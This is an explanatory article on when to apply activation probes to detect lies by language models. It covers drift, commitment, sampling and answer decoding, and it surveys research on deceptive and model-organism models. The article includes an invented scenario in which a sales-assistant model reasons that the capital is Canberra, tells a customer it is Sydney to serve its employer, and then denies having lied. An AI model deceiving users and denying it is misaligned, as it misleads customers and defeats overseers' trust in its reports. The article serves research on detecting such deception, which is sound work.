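# When to Read a Language Model's Activations for Signs of Lying: Before, During or After It Commits to an Answer

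## What a lie detector reads, and the points at which it can read

A lie detector for a language model estimates whether something the model has written is a lie. Some detectors use only text, either examining the model's written reasoning or asking it further questions and studying the replies. Others read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Developers and auditors want such tools because a capable model could give false answers about its own conduct, and the answers alone would not show that they were false. A detector can read activations before the model writes its answer, while it is writing, or afterwards. The concern about waiting is that, once the model has answered, its activations may come to reflect the answer it gave instead of what it previously represented as true.

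### Tokens, layers and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, computing each from the text before it. For every token, the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. These vectors are the activations. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examines two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, or about 131,000 numbers for each token.

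Nobody can read a fact directly off a list like that. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations, such as "this statement is false". The usual kind is linear. It takes the vector h from one token at one layer and computes a score

s = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts that sum up or down, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if h had only three entries, (0.5, −1, 2), with weights (2, 1, 0.5) and b = 1, then w·h + b would be 2 and s would be about 0.88, which a user of the probe would take as a strong sign of falsehood.

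To find w and b, researchers collect replies that they can label as lies or as honest, record h for each, and fit the weights so that lies score near 1 and honest replies near 0. The language model does not change. They also have to pick a layer to record h from, and the last one is often a poor choice. In one of the models Azaria and Mitchell tested, the 20th layer gave 71% average accuracy and the last layer 64%, perhaps because the last layer mainly helps choose the next token.

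What a probe detects depends heavily on its training examples. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses 306 pairs in which the model's reply is identical but the user's instruction asks for honesty in one case and deception in the other. A probe trained on these pairs can't infer the label from the wording of the reply, but it can still infer it from the instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of leak matters. They asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared a right answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. Nearly all the earlier probes they tried rated the wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful, so those probes had learned to detect something closer to disobedience than to lying.

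Research in this field often uses two measures of success. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the detector ranks every lie below every honest answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. It prevents a detector from scoring well just by calling everything honest. If 95% of answers are honest, such a detector is 95% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

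AUROC and balanced accuracy can differ for the same detector. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.3. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so AUROC is 0.75. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the detector correctly classifies one of the two lies and one of the two honest answers, so balanced accuracy is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises balanced accuracy to 0.75. A middling balanced accuracy may therefore reflect a weak signal, or only a badly placed threshold.

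### Lies and mistakes

A lie here is a statement that the model makes while internally representing it as false, whether or not it plans to mislead anyone. A wrong answer is not a lie if the model holds no contrary belief. ("Belief" is shorthand for what the model treats as true, as shown by its activations and behaviour.) For example, a model may be wrong about an event that happened after its training data ended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, would not expect a detector to flag this error, because there is no contrary belief to detect.

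*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds a condition that bears directly on timing: the model must know that it is lying in the same context where it lies. The paper's example is a model fine-tuned (trained further) to claim that the sky is green. The model lies only if it still represents the sky as some other colour when it makes the claim. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the sentence as a reflex, with no internal sign of falsehood. In either case, a probe that reported "no lie" would be right, and an experimenter who had labelled the reply a lie would wrongly count the probe's result as a miss.

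Researchers usually establish that a model believes the contrary of what it said by asking it the same question without pressure. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five replies under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt and treat a consistent answer as the model's default belief. They count any reply that contradicts this belief as a lie, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. They chose this definition on safety grounds, since the user receives the same misinformation either way, but it drops the condition that Cooney and colleagues set.

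Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in the instructions that precede a conversation, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. When the instructions set up an implausible drama instead, a single remark that the role-play was over nearly always got Gemini to identify itself correctly again. In both cases the model contradicts what it says elsewhere, but Smith and colleagues think the Qwen instructions really changed its belief, which would make that answer honest.

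Firmer evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden belief or behaviour. Cooney and colleagues trained one to believe that the user is female and to deny knowing it. The model used feminine endings when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. On questions outside its training, the hidden belief showed in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for a newer one. This is decent evidence that the model uses the belief, but it doesn't prove that the belief is active during every denial.

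A probe that contradicts the model's output does not prove that the model is lying, either. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested two older models on three sets of questions and found that most such disagreements arose where the output or the probe was unsure. Confident contradictions were common in only one of the sets. In one example that looks like a lie, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations gave a probability of 0.9 that "yes" was incorrect.

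### The Canberra exchange

In an invented example, a travel firm uses a language model as a sales assistant and instructs it to keep customers interested in Sydney, where the firm runs its tours. A customer asks which city is the capital of Australia. The model first writes a chain of thought, the reasoning that some models produce before a final answer: "The capital is Canberra. The firm wants customers to choose Sydney. I will say Sydney." Then it answers, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The customer asks, "Did you lie in your last message?" and the model replies, "No." Without the firm's instructions, the same model answers "Canberra" every time.

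A read point is the token position and layer where someone applies a probe. The Canberra exchange has six positions of interest.

| Read point | Token in the Canberra exchange | What a probe can look for there |
|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | The last token before the model begins to write | Which answer is likely; whether the situation invites a lie |
| Inside the reasoning | The full stop after "The capital is Canberra" | Which answer the model favours so far |
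| Token before the answer | "is", just before "Sydney" | Which answer is about to come |
| Answer tokens | "Sydney" | Whether the claim is false |
| End of turn | The marker that closes the model's message | Whether the finished message is false |
| Reply to a follow-up question | "No" | Whether the earlier claim was false, or the denial is |

Strictly, there is no lie to detect at the end of the prompt, since the model has not yet claimed anything. A probe there predicts whether the model will lie, and the model may still answer "Canberra". By the follow-up reply, the model has made two false statements, "Sydney" and "No", and an alarm might concern either. It also matters whether the sentence about Canberra is still in the text the model processes, because many chat systems delete the reasoning between turns.

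Researchers read activations at different tokens. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, read at the last token of each sentence of reasoning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, read at the answer itself. They feed the model both "Yes" and "No" and compare the activations, so they can test answers the model would never have given. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* averages over all the tokens of a reply. In the Canberra exchange, that would mix the activations at "Sydney" with those at five words that an honest answer shares. Von Klinski and colleagues train their own probe on the end-of-turn marker because it carries little meaning and is identical in every message. Cooney and colleagues read at the yes or no that follows "did you lie?" because they conjecture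 that a lie stands out more once the model has to assess what it has just written.

### Commitment and emission

Emission is when the model writes the answer tokens into the transcript, where anyone can see it happen. Commitment is the point after which the model's eventual answer no longer changes. It may come before emission, and researchers have to estimate it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define commitment precisely for yes-or-no questions in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. At each token before the answer, they compute δ = log P(yes) − log P(no), where P is the model's probability of continuing with that answer. The model commits at the earliest token where δ favours its eventual answer, the absolute value of δ is at least 2 (about 88% of the combined probability of yes and no), and the favoured answer does not change before emission. The lead is the number of tokens between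 commitment and emission. This definition does not depend on whether the answer is true. In eight runs that ended in a wrong answer, the model had committed to the error an average of about 19 tokens before writing it.

Other definitions can place the same event at a different point. Scalena and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence, force an answer, and look for the sentence that brings the largest jump in confidence. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looks for the earliest cut after which every forced answer is correct, so a right answer followed by a single wrong one does not count. If the probability of "Sydney" after each of five sentences is 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, and 0.95, the largest jump comes at the third sentence, but the answer is not stable until the fifth. Stability is the better test for a lie detector, because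 a reading taken after the third sentence could still belong to an answer that the model later drops.

Azaria and Mitchell use "commit" in a narrower sense, to mean that a model is stuck with each token it has written. Once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few true ways to finish the sentence. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Writing token by token can therefore lead a model to a falsehood that its earlier computation had not determined.

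### Three forms of the overwriting worry

Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that truth could be read from a model's activations even when its output was wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) placed wrongly answered questions before a test question. One model's output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones. On topics outside its training, it was 71% to 83% accurate, depending on the language model.

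Something could overwrite this representation of the truth before the detector reads it. Three different events fit this description, and they call for different responses.

Post-answer drift is a change, after the model gives its answer, in what activations at later positions indicate about the truth of that answer. In the Canberra exchange, drift would mean that a probe classifies the claim as false at "Sydney" but as true by the time the model writes "No". The activations at "Sydney" don't change, so an auditor who stored or recomputed them could still apply the probe there. Drift is different from persistence, which is when a model sticks to an answer it has already given. A model can keep denying the lie while its activations still indicate that the claim is false. Lampinen and colleagues show that a probe's classifications can reverse at later positions. After they replayed a conversation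 about machine consciousness to a model, their probe's results reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but hardly changed for basic science. However, those were whole conversations that pushed towards a conclusion, and a single wrong answer may have much less effect.

Late-layer override happens at a single token. At the word "is", the middle layers might favour "Canberra" and the late layers "Sydney". *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports something of this kind when a user states an opinion. In Llama 8B, which has 32 layers, the opinion becomes dominant at about layer 19, and the difference from a run without the opinion peaks near layer 23. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) traces a similar effect, in prompts full of wrong examples, to late attention heads, which carry information over from earlier tokens. The remedy would be to read a lower layer at the same token.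 It is less clear that the lower layers hold a belief which the upper ones override, since they may just hold an unfinished computation. Reading a lower layer would also not fix drift, because the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues measured appear about a third of the way up the model, at the first layers where factuality can be read.

Training can also replace the belief itself. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that treat a false claim as fact, for instance that cakes usually bake at 450°F. Many such claims survived direct challenge, and the model's activations represented them much as they represent true ones. Beliefs in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, stayed brittle, and the activations still distinguished them from true beliefs. In *Can you make models believe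 false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to adopt whatever fact a special tag in the prompt contains. They translated its middle-layer activations into vocabulary and counted words like "false" and "wrong". When the tag held a false fact, the original model's activations yielded many of these words and the trained model's hardly any. The new belief was still shallower than one trained in directly, and gave way more often when a user pushed back.

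Choosing another read point does not help if training has replaced the model's belief. If training had led the model in the Canberra exchange to believe that Sydney is the capital, its answer would be a mistake, and a probe that found no lie at any of the six positions would be correct.

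## Theory: what can and cannot change once an answer is written

If waiting makes a detector's reading worse, the cause must be post-answer drift. Writing more text doesn't change a language model's activations at the tokens already written, so drift can only be a difference between those activations and the ones at new tokens.

### Why later text leaves earlier activations alone

Nearly all current language models are causal transformers. "Causal" means that the computation at a token can use that token and earlier ones, but never later ones. Call the tokens of a transcript x₁, x₂, and so on, and write h(i, ℓ) for the activations at token i after layer ℓ. Leaving out some details, the model computes them like this:

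1. It looks up a starting vector h(i, 0) for the token xᵢ. Nothing else in the text affects this vector.
2. At each layer, it multiplies h(i, ℓ−1) by three fixed matrices, which gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ.
3. It compares the query at token i with the keys at tokens 1 to i. Token j gets the weight a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d), where d is the length of a key and the sum runs over m = 1 to i. Tokens after i get a weight of zero.
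4. It adds the weighted sum of the values, Σ a(i, j)vⱼ, to h(i, ℓ−1), and processes the result further without looking at any other token. This gives h(i, ℓ).

The starting vector at token i depends only on xᵢ. If, at one layer, the activation at each of tokens 1 to i depends only on the text up to that token, then the same is true at the next layer, because steps 2 to 4 use no other information. By induction, it is true at every layer. In the Canberra exchange, the activations at "Sydney" would be the same whether the customer then asked about lying, asked about the weather, or left the chat.

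Models usually store the keys and values for each token so that they don't have to recompute them for every new word. If this store is lost, anyone with the model and the exact text can run the text through again and recover the same activations, apart from rounding. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) replays prompts and replies through Qwen3-8B in this way, and reads layer 18 of 36 at six places between the start of the reply and the answer itself. The rounding is usually tolerable. In a check by Zhang and colleagues, log-probabilities from a replay had an error of 0.125, against a commitment threshold of 2.

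Reading before or after the answer means reading the activations at a token that comes before or after it, so an auditor can take a "before" reading months after the conversation ended.

The model computes new activations at each later token, such as the "No" it writes in reply to the customer's question, using the keys and values from "Sydney" and the rest of the text so far. The earlier information is still available, but the model need not carry it forward to the place where a probe is reading. Layer 16 at "No" can also use "Sydney" only as it stood in the output of layer 15. If the falsehood first becomes readable at "Sydney" in that output, layers 1 to 15 at "No" can't have copied it from there, although they might work it out afresh. A probe on a low layer of a late token could miss the lie for this reason alone.

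### When the text itself changes

All this assumes the same model and the same text from the first token onwards. Chat systems often change the earlier text. By the time the customer in the Canberra exchange asks about lying, the chat template (the set of rules that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens) may have deleted the reasoning, including "The capital is Canberra." The model then computes a second set of activations at "Sydney" from the shorter text, and uses this set when it answers "No". Replaying the original text would still produce the first set.

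Long conversations cause similar trouble when the system drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. If it drops the travel firm's instructions, the remaining text contains no visible reason for the model to name Sydney, and the activations may look like those of an honest mistake. Editing a message or inserting a document near the top also changes everything computed after that point, and so does updating the model.

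An auditor therefore needs the model version and the exact tokens behind each reply, including instructions and reasoning that the customer never saw. If a template deletes the reasoning, the activations at "Sydney" before and after the deletion come from two different texts, so a difference in activations is not evidence of drift.

### What random sampling hides from an early reading

Reading early also has a limit, because the answer can depend on a random choice that has not yet been made. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that the Canberra model writes no reasoning, and that at the word "is" it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4. In a thousand runs it will lie about 600 times and answer honestly about 400 times. But the text up to "is" is the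 same in every run, so the activations are too, and any probe gives every run the same score. Its AUROC on these runs is exactly 0.5, counting ties as half, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. The activations first differ when the model processes the sampled word as input.

An early probe can still score well on a mixed set of prompts. Suppose one prompt produces lies 90% of the time and another produces them 10% of the time, with equally many runs of each. A probe that only distinguishes the two prompts will have an AUROC of 0.90 but do no better than chance within either one. Such a probe measures how likely a lie is, which is useful for deciding which conversations to watch, but it can't identify which replies were lies. Testing it on lies and truths sampled from a single prompt reveals this limitation.

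*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for predicting whether an answer will be correct. A probe can make this prediction across questions by recognising which ones are hard. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated two answers to the same question. This fits the sampling argument, because two runs that have started to reason already contain different words.

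When a model reasons before it answers, the sampled token that decides the answer may come much earlier in the text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that a few tokens can determine the outcome in this way, and found cases in GPT-3.5 where one token moved the model from low to high confidence in a final answer. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured this more precisely. They took one piece of reasoning for each of 100 multiple-choice questions, went back to every token (or every sentence, for a second model), and generated 200 new continuations for each plausible next token. The mix of final answers mostly stayed flat or drifted slowly, but changed suddenly at a few forking points.

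Smaller samples would have hidden this pattern, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations. If the true chance of a lie is 30%, an estimate from 20 continuations has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and one from 200 has a standard error of about 3. Bigelow and colleagues studied only two models with 8 billion parameters each, and they counted answers rather than lies. Still, anyone testing an early probe could use their method to estimate the highest accuracy the probe could reach. If 30% of continuations from some point end in a lie, no probe at that point can classify more than 70% of them correctly.

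Sampling can also make a model give a false answer even when it assigns the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two models a 20-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. After the sampling software discarded very unlikely tokens, the false answer was still possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 26B and 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Shkolnikov argues that such false outputs are not evidence of a preference for deceiving.

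That is right about motive, but a lie detector is meant to identify lies, whatever the motive. In the sense used here, a statement is a lie if the model represents it as false once it has written it, however the word was chosen. A probe just before the answer would have found the model favouring the true answer, so only a probe at the answer or later could detect the lie.

If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt does determine the answer, and randomness sets no limit on an early probe.

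### A reading that flips while the truth signal stays put

Since drift can happen only at new tokens, studying it means comparing probe scores at different places in the text. Those scores can be misleading. In the following invented example, the activations have just two ingredients:

h = t·u + p·v

Here u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The number t (for truth) is +1 for a statement the model represents as true and −1 for one it represents as false. The number p (for persistence) is how firmly the model is set to keep the statement.

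A researcher trains a probe on statements where truth and persistence go together, with true statements at (t, p) = (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). Any weights αu + βv with α + β above zero will separate these perfectly, so the data don't determine how much the probe should rely on truth and how much on persistence. Common fitting methods penalise large weights and so give u and v equal weight. Up to scale, the result is w = u + v, and the score w·h is t + p. In this example a positive score means "true".

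Now the model gives a wrong answer that it represents as false, and over the following turns it settles into defending it.

| Moment | t | p | Score with w = u + v | Score with w = u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the answer | −1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Some turns later | −1 | 1.4 | +0.4 | −1 |

The probe's reading flips from "false" to "true", although t has not changed. A real change of belief, to (0.2, 0.2), would also have given a reading of +0.4. Anyone who trains a probe at one point in a conversation and applies it unchanged at later points faces this ambiguity.

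The solution is training data in which truth and persistence vary independently. The set needs true statements that the model is ready to drop and false ones that it keeps, as well as true ones that it keeps and false ones that it drops. With equal numbers of all four, persistence does not predict the label, and the fitted weights point along u. Researchers could collect right and wrong answers over several turns, including some that the model defends and some that it abandons, and label them by truth alone. They would need to check that persistence varies, for instance by measuring how often the model retracts an answer when a user challenges it.

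Von Klinski and colleagues tried a similar fix for probes that confuse truth with obedience. They added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to always answer incorrectly, inserted both the right and the wrong answer, and labelled each by its truth. In this part of the training data, the obedient answer was therefore the false one. On their test with brackets, the new probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on Llama 3.3 70B, while an earlier probe trained on similar statements without the added questions had 0.105. Another earlier probe was trained on nearly 130,000 replies, with true and false replies to the same context, but scored only 0.032, so using such replies was not enough by itself.

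A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers built the training data around the confusion that the test measures. The probe's improvement on role-play is better evidence. When true and false answers both followed the same role-play prompt, it scored 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the earlier probe. But the method only removes confusions that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe from Cooney, Africa and Irving was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions, but scored 0.171 on the role-play comparison. All of these tests used single-turn conversations, so we don't yet know whether persistence misleads real probes as it does in the example.

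### The finite-answer theory of commitment

If activations come to reflect the answer a model is keeping, they may do so before the answer is written. Zhang and colleagues developed their theory to identify when a model settles on an answer. Stopping the model partway, letting it finish, and checking whether the answer changes cannot show this if the software always picks the most probable token, because a restart from any point reproduces the same ending.

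Their theory instead uses δ, the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Each answer can be worded in several ways, so they list the phrases that count as "yes" and those that count as "no", and add up the probabilities on each side. A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it.

For example, partway through its working, a model might assign a probability of 0.001 to jumping straight to "Verdict: yes" and 0.0001 to "Verdict: no". Both are tiny because more working should come first. But "yes" is ten times as likely, so δ is about 2.3, above the threshold of 2. This counts as commitment only if "yes" then stays ahead until the model answers.

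Zhang and colleagues applied this to 352 runs of Qwen3-4B. In most of them, the model filled in a five-line template that ended with its verdict on whether the sum of four numbers was even. In the rest, it compared two sums. They then repeated the experiment with stricter templates.

| Task | Mean lead in tokens, main runs | Mean lead in tokens, stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 | 3.5 |
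| Same, with a reworded prompt | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same, answering "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than the other? | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The lead is positive throughout, and in the main runs it stays positive even at a much higher threshold of 8. Its length depends heavily on the template. On the parity tasks, the template has the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so a lead of three or four tokens may mean only that the model settled on its verdict once it had written that word. The comparison task is better evidence of early commitment, though its template also makes the model write out both sums first.

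Commitment is also hard to detect as it happens, though easy to find afterwards. One simple rule was to count the model as committed once δ had passed the threshold and kept its sign for three tokens. On the parity tasks, this rule predicted the eventual answer correctly only 51% to 52% of the time, because δ often changed sign later. Rules tuned for each task were correct 89% to 100% of the time on new runs.

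The most important point for lie detection is that δ follows the model's eventual answer, not the truth. All eight early commitments to an error came from the comparison task, where the model was wrong in 10 of 64 runs. In those eight runs, its final margin was smaller than when it was right (6.2 against 13.8) and δ changed sign more often. This might be a sign of some doubt, but eight runs are too few to support a conclusion. As far as anyone knows, none of the ten errors was a lie, since the model was just bad at the sums. In the Canberra exchange, a strong δ would show that "Sydney" was coming, but it would look the same if the model sincerely believed that Sydney was the capital.

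The theory therefore weakens the case for treating the moment of writing as the dividing line. A probe on the last token before the answer may be reading a model that committed to that answer twenty tokens earlier. If commitment distorts the truth signal, that reading comes too late to avoid the distortion. The theory doesn't show that commitment has this effect, because δ measures only which answer is ahead.

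All these runs used the most probable token at every step. With random sampling, "committed" would imply less certainty about the answer, because at δ = 2 the other answer still has about 12% of the two answers' combined probability. If the model had to answer at once, roughly one run in eight could give that other answer.

### Secret choices and later reports

A model that answers a question about its own past does so with new activations. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the problem with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, which it could not do if it had picked one at the start.

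In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a version of the game in which they gave a model ten numbers and told it to choose one secretly, while a second model asked yes-or-no questions. After each turn they copied the conversation and, in the copy only, asked the first model which number it had chosen. GPT-4o changed its reply on 43% of turns, DeepSeek-V3.1 on 38% and Seed-1.6 on 17%, and nearly every game had at least one change. Luo and colleagues treat these replies as measurements of an internal belief and conclude that the belief drifts.

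Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. The objection to this inference rests on the same fact as the sampling argument. If the model is told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", every run has the same text at that point and so the same activations. When different runs later name different numbers, the difference must have arisen after that point. A single run also proves little, because the question about the secret adds new text, and the reply reflects the model's state after processing it.

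Shkolnikov tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the models were only told to choose, their later answers were spread over the ten options and changed from turn to turn, much as Luo and colleagues found. When the instructions named the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and their answers nearly stopped changing between turns. Shkolnikov also let a model pick an option by sampling and added the pick to the text. Later answers matched it in about 99% of cases. The first version of the experiment used a more forceful question than Luo and colleagues had used for numbers, so Shkolnikov collected the data for that part again, and the main results held.

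The critique is convincing on its central point, but identical text rules out only a choice that differs between runs. A model could still make the same choice in every run, for example by always settling on the largest number in the list. The evidence against this is the spread of answers, since a model that had firmly settled on one number should name it every time. The comparison with a stated choice is also a little unfair to Luo and colleagues. The secret was written in the text, so the models only had to look it up, and their success doesn't show that they can hold an unwritten choice.

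Luo and colleagues also have a partial defence. They set most of the answering models to pick the most probable token, so random sampling by those models can't explain the changes. Each new question and answer altered the text, and the favoured number changed with it. This is good evidence that the models held no firm choice, but not that they held one and then lost it, as "drift" suggests. The two sides nearly agree on the practical lesson, because Luo and colleagues also report that the target does not change when it is given in the text.

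In a separate test that doesn't rely on recall, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025, *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*) told models to think of a number from 1 to 10. They then asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, 200 times each, in separate conversations. If a model had chosen a number before hearing the question, its ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1. For 11 of 17 models the total was 0.05 or less, because they almost always answered no.

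Three models had totals close to 1, but this is weak evidence that they had chosen a number. A model that says yes to each of ten numbers 10% of the time also has a total of 1 without choosing anything. One of the three, a GPT-4o version from August 2024, had a total of 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, which no fixed choice would produce.

Shanahan and colleagues noted that a model could record its secret choice of object in a monologue that the user doesn't see. Different runs would then contain different text, and the choice would exist before anyone asked about it. If the chat template deletes that monologue between turns, the choice is lost unless later text reveals it. In Luo and colleagues' number game, reasoning versions changed their reply more often than ordinary ones for DeepSeek (54%) and Seed (29%). Luo and colleagues suspect overthinking, but deleted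 reasoning would have the same effect.

Explanations have the same weakness as reports. Shkolnikov asked the models why they had chosen an option, and their explanations fitted whichever option sampling had produced. When the instructions supplied a reason along with the choice, the models gave that reason. So a fluent explanation can be a post-hoc rationalisation, and its fluency doesn't help to distinguish it from an accurate account of why the model chose the option.

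A model has a better basis for answering "Did you lie in your last message?" than for answering a question about a secret number. Its claim about Sydney is in the text, and what it learned in training about Australia's capital is still in its weights, so it can judge the claim again. A probe on its reply may correctly find that the model now represents the claim as false. To learn whether the model also represented it as false when it wrote "Sydney", an auditor must replay the original text and read the activations at that point.

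## Probes that decode the answer before it is written

An auditor who wants to read a model's activations before it commits to an answer needs to know when it commits. Researchers train probes to predict, from activations before or during the chain of thought, which answer the model will eventually give. Like the log-odds that Zhang and colleagues tracked, these probes track the eventual answer rather than its truth, but their results affect where a lie detector should read. If a model settles on "Sydney" before it writes any reasoning, every reading taken during the reasoning comes after commitment. Early commitment also raises doubts about whether the reasoning is faithful, because it may be a post-hoc rationalisation.

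The studies disagree about how early models commit, and much of the disagreement seems to come from the questions they used.

### Answers readable before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five small models at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether a social behaviour is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each kind, the researchers averaged the activations for training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. They scored each new question by how closely its activations aligned with that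 direction.

The AUROC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 pairs of model and task. The results for Gemma 2 9B show the pattern:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helps most. For the other four models, its AUROC on that task was only 0.69 to 0.78. This makes sense if the models work out those answers while they write.

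The model gets about 12% of the anachronism questions wrong, so a probe that detected the correct answer could not have scored 0.999 on them. The probe must be detecting the model's own judgement, even when that judgement is wrong.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 pairs, this changed at most 20% of the answers, so the models mostly didn't need their reasoning. But when they replaced it with mistaken reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, so a model can drop an answer it already has when the text argues for another.

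*MicroLens* (2026) uses lenses, which translate the activations at a token into words from the model's vocabulary. In one example, Gemma-3-4B had to work out which country a landmark was in and then name that country's capital. At the question mark, "Canberra" was the top-ranked word from layer 25 of 34 onward, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. The landmark was not in Canberra, so the lens can't simply have picked up the landmark's location.

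*Committed Before Reasoning* uses a trick question in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. The study read the model's activations with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text.

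Five of the six runs that ended in "drive" also gave "walk" at that point. The study suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. This fits with nine of the ten correct answers having come with the model's thinking mode on. If the suggestion is right, those five runs had not yet committed to an answer.

This evidence is weak because it comes from one question, one model and 22 runs. The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. As a check, the study applied it to activations that included the written recommendation to walk. The oracle answered "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give.

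### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. At points throughout the reasoning, they compared three ways to predict which of four options the model would choose:

- An attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the activations at all the tokens so far and learns which tokens to weight most.
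- Forced answering, which cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose.
- A monitor, here another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), which reads only the text and can decline to guess.

The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor became accurate only once the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved together.

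Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the monitor improved during the reasoning. A difference near 0 means the answer becomes readable from the text about as fast as from the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions but didn't disappear.

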